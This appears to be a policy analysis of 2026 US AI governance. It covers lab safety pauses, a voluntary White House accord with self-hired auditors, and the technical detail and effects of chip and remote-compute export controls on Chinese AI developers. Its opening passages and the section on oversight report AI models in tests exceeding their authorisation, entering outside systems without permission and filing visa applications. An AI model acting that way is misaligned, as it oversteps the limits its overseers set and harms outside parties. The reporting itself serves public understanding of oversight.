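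OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, acknowledged that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

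Anthropic also slowed some of its work after its models entered outside systems without permission during tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The new monitoring takes about 20 per cent of compute, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Losing a fifth of all its compute would set a laboratory back by about a month, by the Institute for Progress's conversion. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, total 25 days. Even if all its progress had stopped, which it did not, that would be about 12 per cent of a seven-month lead over China. In October, Epoch AI still put open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking. The pauses were too short for this to prove much about longer ones, but they are hard to reconcile with Bessent's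 claim that the United States cannot pause.

OpenAI said it paused for reasons of security and control, and did not make its pauses conditional on what competitors did. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, did cite rivals as a reason for urgency in safety work. In remarks quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, he spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

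The August pause on Astra is particularly good evidence because it followed a rule OpenAI had already written. Under the 2025 framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, not only before release. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. It confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began offering customers a restricted version two days later, less than four weeks after the pause began.

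The incidents also gave OpenAI strong business reasons to stop. A model that attacks other companies can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so even a purely self-interested company might well have stopped. A danger that customers cannot see and that may not appear for years is a harder test of a company's caution. OpenAI has said it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely, but that promise will be much harder to keep if a competitor seems about to do it first.

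### Who checks the companies

The administration has asked the companies for better controls but has refused to slow them down. Its June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system in which the government can examine the most capable models early. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

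PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant's account that Trump had planned to sign the longer version but delayed after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. In that account, the pressure came from American business and had nothing to do with China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026). Keeping the 60 days that the government gave up would probably have had little effect on the US lead over China, because a developer can continue its research while officials examine a finished model.

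Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise to monitor their models during training and use and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. They add that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

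Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new legal requirements. On 3 December, Trump's officials and the companies agreed on dates for some of the promises, which CNA lists.

| Promise | Date | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and reach | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The company's own team and its external auditor |
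| An internal team to test the controls | 31 December 2026 | The board committee |
| An external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | The board committee, which receives its findings |
| An independent committee of the board | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | The accord names nobody |

The auditors are the only outsiders in this system, and the companies hire them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. An auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. Those standards will be each company's internal ones, so a company with weak standards could pass while one with stronger standards fails.

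According to an Indian analysis reported by IANS, the US government depends on assurances from the companies until it can assess advanced systems itself. Government testers already examine frontier models, so this slightly understates what the government can do. But those examinations depend on the developers' cooperation, and neither the June order nor the accord gives officials the power to stop a release.

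The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may propose something stronger. Its stated purpose is to ensure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It must also report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its members include the vice president, Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Several members have publicly argued for developing AI quickly, and they will help assess the risks of doing so.

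Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from that date, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The group has commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

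The group has been firmer about accidents. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the group's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. Emil Michael, who had argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is building a system for laboratories to report breaches and other failures. These reports could give officials their first regular view of what goes wrong inside the companies. The leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report. Under the accord, a company whose auditor finds serious faults answers only to its own board.

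## How the controls on chips and remote computing work

Export controls have much more force than the White House accord. Anyone who deliberately ships a restricted chip to China without a licence can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a foreign company that breaks the rules can lose its access to American technology. The hard part for BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the rules, is defining the goods and customers they cover so precisely that nobody can legally supply China with the compute BIS wants to withhold.

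### How BIS measures a chip

BIS gives each chip a score, total processing performance (TPP), and restricts the chips that score too highly. The formula is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition, the two steps that AI models repeat most often. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying the operation count by the bit length gives nearly the same score for both.

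Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, but BIS doesn't count that.)

Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has been in the most restricted class. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a company could otherwise split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and join them in the server. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is in the most restricted class if its density is at least 5.92. A second class covers somewhat weaker chips.

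The table applies the formula to the speeds Nvidia publishes. Several of these chips exist only because of the rules.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Speed of links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Designed to pass the 2022 rule; restricted since October 2023 |
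| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Designed to pass the 2022 rule; restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Designed to pass the 2023 rule; blocked in April 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | BIS has considered applications case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Too powerful for the January 2026 policy |

### Chip factories and foreign-made goods

Restrictions on chips would not work for long if China could make equally good ones. The October 2022 rule therefore also limited the production of certain chips in China and the supply of equipment for making them, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2023). BIS tightened the equipment controls a year later, saying it wanted to keep countries under an American arms embargo from modernising their armed forces and to weaken their ability to violate human rights (BIS, 2023). A government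 that wants a long lead should worry more about chipmaking machines than about chips, because a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of compute while a machine can keep adding more for many years.

The most important of these machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the kind that uses extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine patterns in one pass. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell this kind to China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more of the chips.

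The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, because Dutch and Japanese suppliers could otherwise have taken the business that American ones gave up. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to more of ASML's machines that September. In September 2024 BIS issued a rule to match controls that partner countries had adopted, and SIA (2024) submitted comments on the rule.

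Most of the restricted chips are also made abroad. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers in several countries. BIS controls these goods through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made chip above the limits if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it relies on essential equipment that is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule covers almost all such chips, including those that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese one makes. A chip remains subject to the controls after someone builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026).

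In December 2024, the United States extended this approach to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and comes mostly from South Korea. It exempted countries with similar equipment controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

### Closing one gap after another

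The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model, so slow links are a handicap. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the processing speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Chinese developers could buy them legally, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that made it famous.

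In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed, kept the limit on processing speed and added one on density. To cover Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, it also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. By the autumn of 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports to about 40 countries needed a licence whoever the buyer was.

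Most people thought this still left Chinese companies free to rent chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there that served customers in China.

Another gap was at the factories. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made it for another customer. In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS (2026) later explained that they could do so by relying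 on an approved or authorised designer or an approved packaging company.

The Biden administration made its most ambitious attempt in its last week, when BIS set out the AI Diffusion Rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a licence to send the top class of chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the weaker class needed a licence only for listed countries and for companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. The rule also restricted the export of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

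Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested. Many feared that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones.

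The administration had no replacement ready for the Diffusion Rule. The rule had also rewritten some older requirements, so exporters were unsure whether those had lapsed too. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that sales to Chinese companies outside China still needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so it stayed in force when the administration decided not to enforce that rule.

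### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, the threshold of the second class for chips of its density. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory delivers data about 20 per cent faster. Memory speed matters more for running a model than for training it, because much of the time needed to generate an answer is spent fetching the model's parameters from memory. BIS had been measuring chips mainly by their usefulness for training, just as reasoning models were making it more valuable to run models for longer.

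In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement amounted to a ban, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders. The company said officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July the administration promised to grant licences after all. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology, and also linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

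Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The government's share would rise to 25 per cent. He said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, and that conditions would protect national security. He also said Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not included.

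BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such applications, but it now considers each one on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but because the chips come from Taiwan to be tested, the government can collect the 25 per cent as a tariff when they arrive.

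BIS justified the change by the need to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Officials had given much the same reason for keeping such chips out of China. Both arguments could be sincere, because a lead can mean having much more compute than China or having China depend on American suppliers. Selling chips reduces the first kind of lead and is meant to increase the second. The policy closely resembles the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022, under which China could have good technology as long as the United States had better. For example, an American company can use a B200, which has more than twice the TPP of the H200 that its Chinese competitor can apply to buy.

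The US can also trade its controls for concessions from China. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the subsidiaries they own at least half of, which stopped them from buying through a new subsidiary. China objected and tightened its controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce, BIS suspended the change for a year in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Such a concession may be worth making, but if the government is willing to trade a control away, the control is probably less essential than officials claimed when they introduced it.

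### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for restricted chips going to any foreign data centre that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these places. BIS says these companies could use the computing power to train and run models that help develop weapons, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. These reasons depend only on moderate forms of the military and cyber premises, because a model can help with any of those things without being the first of its kind.

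A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips to which these customers have access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s (or 333 B200s). At full speed, that many H100s could do about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. Chips achieve perhaps 40 per cent of their maximum speed in training, which reduces this to about 3 × 10^17. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 2 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, so a data centre at the limit could do roughly a tenth of that work in three months.

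WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence. But the threshold limits only how many chips a customer can use at once, not for how long. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. A customer with 760 H100s could do the same in about five months. Under this threshold, it would therefore be very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but much easier to train a good small one.

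A data centre operator cannot avoid the 12 million TPP limit by splitting a customer's chips between "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool. Chips at unconnected sites, however, seem not to count towards the same total. They would be of little use for training one large model, but a company could run copies of a finished model on them.

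Holland & Knight explains that the BIS rule can also apply when a non-Chinese company rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to it. So a supplier must ask a data centre for information about its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, the supplier is legally presumed to know about the forbidden use. Many operators won't have this information, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their existing contracts may not entitle them to ask for it.

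The obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve Norwegian customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. Shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

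The only general exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social media. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. BIS does not consider recommender systems the same kind of threat. The data centre must provide the computing power only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. A customer could use the same chips to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next, so the exemption will work only if somebody checks how the chips are used.

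The rule covers chips that go to foreign countries or move within them, so on its face it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data centre in the United States, though American officials can inspect those data centres far more easily than ones abroad.

### Five new countries and the United Arab Emirates

The November rule also requires a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS believes chips sent there are unusually likely to end up with forbidden users. When it reviews each application, it considers how well the country's export controls work and how much its government helps with enforcement.

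Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report on each shipment. They must still obey the limit on serving Chinese customers. BIS evidently thinks that American companies in these five countries are less likely to let chips be diverted. Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centres abroad could discourage these more trusted operators from building there.

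Many buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which is not one of the five, also need a licence. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favoured group that otherwise consists of NATO members and other allies. According to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. BIS (2026) allowed the UAE government and approved companies to obtain AI chips without a licence.

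Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved companies, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, four other American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42. The Emirati companies' approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

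Everyone else in the UAE still needed a licence after July, although Baker McKenzie noted that BIS put part of that requirement only in its explanatory comments. Holland & Knight lists a UAE requirement, with an exception for the approved buyers, among the changes made in November. Most likely, BIS has now written into the regulations what it announced in July. The worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to data centres in the UAE.

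The November rule also makes it harder to get a restricted chip manufactured under a false description. For designers from the riskier countries, BIS removed two of the ways a factory could show that an advanced processor was not a restricted AI chip. In most of these cases the designer now needs BIS's approval. Holland & Knight warns that the rule will also hurt some friendly countries, since Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for automatic authorisation.

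In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That description fits the B200 better than the H200, which Chinese companies can now apply to buy for use in China. If a Chinese company wants to rent more than 760 H200s in Malaysia, the data centre needs a licence. BIS decides both kinds of application case by case, so much will depend on its officials' discretion.

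### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS is the rule's official author, but BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued more forcefully than almost any other official for beating China.

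Export control law covers goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip in another country receives none of these, so BIS may lack the authority to regulate such rentals. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it did not think it already had that authority. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law, and its sponsors will have to start again if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS can answer that its new rule regulates where the chips go and how their owners use them, not the rental service itself.

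The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, and the example in BIS's regulations was a Chinese cloud company operating in another country. BIS now maintains that this wording already covered a data centre owned by someone else if a Chinese company was its main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review remarks on how odd it is for a new requirement to turn out to have existed unnoticed for years, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

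### Megaspeed and the problem of proof

The difference between buying and renting is central to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology in less than two years, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating. Neither government had charged the company yet. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had been diverted.

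An investigator would have to consider three possibilities. If somebody moved chips from Megaspeed's data centres to China without a licence, that would be smuggling. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, its purchases would have needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, so the case would depend on company records and on who actually controlled the business. If Megaspeed was independent and only rented its chips to Chinese customers, it was doing what most lawyers thought legal until November 2026. Under BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule, those rentals would not be legal if Chinese customers had used more than half of the computing power.

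Smuggling is easier to prosecute than remote rental. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using false paperwork about the goods and their destination. Prosecutors could show that the chips were going to a forbidden place. In a rental case, the chips may be where the paperwork says they are, and the evidence is in customer contracts and usage records held by a foreign company.

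BIS has few people to look for such evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule partly makes up for this shortage by requiring suppliers and data centres to check their own customers. Companies that fear losing access to American chips have good reason to check properly, but they also earn money from every customer they accept.

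## Whether the controls lengthen the lead

Export controls lengthen the American lead only if a shortage of chips delays or weakens Chinese models. A developer with fewer chips may learn to use them better, so the controls could keep many chips out of China and still have little effect on the lead. Even if the controls lengthen the lead, they could have little effect on the Chinese military, because an army can download a model that somebody else trained.

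Military use is probably the hardest to prevent. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, and a user may not need their own chips at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, who asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of one person's movements in Chengdu. Moonshot had been secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude, so an American model received the footage.

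Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models since 2023, a period that includes nearly all the time the controls have existed. The controls may have made no difference, or they may have held back an industry that would otherwise have caught up. American laboratories were also speeding up during those years, and Chinese ones were learning from American models, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether the controls lengthened it.

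### Late models in November 2026

The most direct evidence of a delay is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. It hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule on rented compute could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it lost all its foreign compute.

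The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so the report's account of its effects is mostly a forecast. The report does offer evidence that American companies' defences against distillation already work, because one of the sources blamed the existing delay partly on them.

Moonshot's forecast is a worst case, because BIS still allows rentals below its threshold and considers larger ones individually. But Moonshot is unusually exposed to limits on renting chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters and other reports, Moonshot has given up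 a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and compute inside China cannot fully replace what it rents abroad.

If the interval between Moonshot's releases doubled from six months to 12, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, and six months further just before each release. It would fall further still if the lost compute also made its models weaker. China as a whole would lose less ground if another developer released a good model in between.

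That is quite likely, because Chinese developers do not all depend on the same chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than others do. If their releases slow in 2027 and other developers' releases do not, that will be much better evidence about the rental rule than the national average. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that defences against distillation should have an earlier effect, since they interfere with the refinements developers make between flagship models. Losing rented compute interferes with pretraining, the long first stage that gives a flagship its basic abilities.

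Chip rental prices offer some evidence that does not depend on anyone's account of a company's plans. The Business Times reported that renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7 per cent. Asian data centres were also looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices fall for other reasons, but a drop is what one would expect if a large group of customers had started to leave.

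Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the gap could widen to nine months, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. It reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for the best American one, but recent changes to the index's methods had slightly hurt Chinese models.

### What Chinese developers say

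Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributed this to less training compute. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's compute.

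These statements are fairly convincing because companies seldom advertise their weaknesses. They suggest that the shortage hurts research first, since a company short of chips will usually serve its paying customers before it tries risky experiments.

After the November rule, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that the chip rules and the defences against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. But Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, said the effect on businesses that build products with AI had been minimal, because few of them train their own models. If he is right, the controls interfere much less with China's policy of spreading AI through its economy than with its attempt to reach the frontier.

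Estimates of China's share of the world's compute also point to a shortage. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and they counted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that served a Chinese company did not count as Chinese. The Institute for Progress more recently estimated that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That estimate includes rented machines, so it describes the developers' position better.

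### Smuggling

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling comes from a 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because participants hide the trade, so Grunewald and Fist had to rely on press investigations and other public evidence.

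Even the low end, 10,000 chips, is significant for a single developer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, about a fifth as many. But 10,000 chips would not be enough to train a frontier model today. Smuggled chips are also harder to use than legal ones, because buyers cannot count on repairs and may receive them in small batches that are difficult to combine.

In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in three months. It found servers with eight B200 chips selling for about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, with the processing power of roughly 37,000 H100s. A year of purchases at that rate would equal about 150,000 H100s, which is close to the middle estimate for 2024. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the buyers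 also bought older chips and the estimates cover different years.

Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not cancel their effect. IFP projected that, even with smuggling, the United States would add ten times as much compute as China in 2026. BIS could restore much of the lost effect with more inspectors, which would provoke China far less than another rule.

### Renting, saving and making compute

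Renting compute was cheaper and safer than smuggling until November. Moonshot is still trying to rent and, according to GSMinfo, has been looking for more compute in Europe. The new limit applies there too, so renting can help only if Moonshot stays below the limit, obtains a licence through its supplier, or uses the grace period that existing data centres have until February 2027.

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Z.AI claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two or three trillion, according to The Business Times. The general trend toward greater efficiency is well established. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months.

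Efficiency gains help a laboratory keep up more than they help it overtake. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training, an American laboratory with ten times the compute can use it too and keep its tenfold advantage. But efficiency gains do shorten the time that the controls can keep any particular capability out of China. At Epoch's rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,500 a year later.

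Domestic chips are China's most important alternative in the long run. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He expected Huawei to make more chips each year but Nvidia's output to grow faster. These figures are plans and projections, and Huawei does not publish how many chips it makes.

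The quality gap is easier to check. The table compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin, using the specifications in Tom's Hardware.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task | 18 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 2 times |
| Memory speed | 4 terabytes per second | 19 to 22 terabytes per second | About 5 times |
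| Speed of links to other chips | 2 terabytes per second | 2.6 terabytes per second | 1.3 times |

The 950DT can do about one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, half that of the H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei comes much closer to matching Nvidia on the links between chips, so it can partly compensate by joining more chips together. China has the electricity for this, but each additional chip uses scarce factory capacity, and large clusters break down more often.

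Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times. If those models perform well and their developers can show that they trained them entirely on Chinese hardware, the case for relying on chip controls will be considerably weaker.

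### The H200s China did not buy

Chinese developers had bought hardly any H200s by February 2026, even though Trump had allowed sales. This is surprising if they are so short of compute. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that month that Washington had approved small amounts but that the company had yet to earn any revenue from them. She did not know whether China would let the chips in.

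One explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect Huawei. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had told agents that H200s were not permitted. Chinese regulators had also questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible back doors in the weaker H20, so they may have distrusted the chips or wanted others to distrust them. Another explanation is that the American conditions, including laboratory tests and a cap on volume, made the purchases slow and unattractive. Chinese companies could also rent newer chips abroad, which made an H200 in China less valuable to them.

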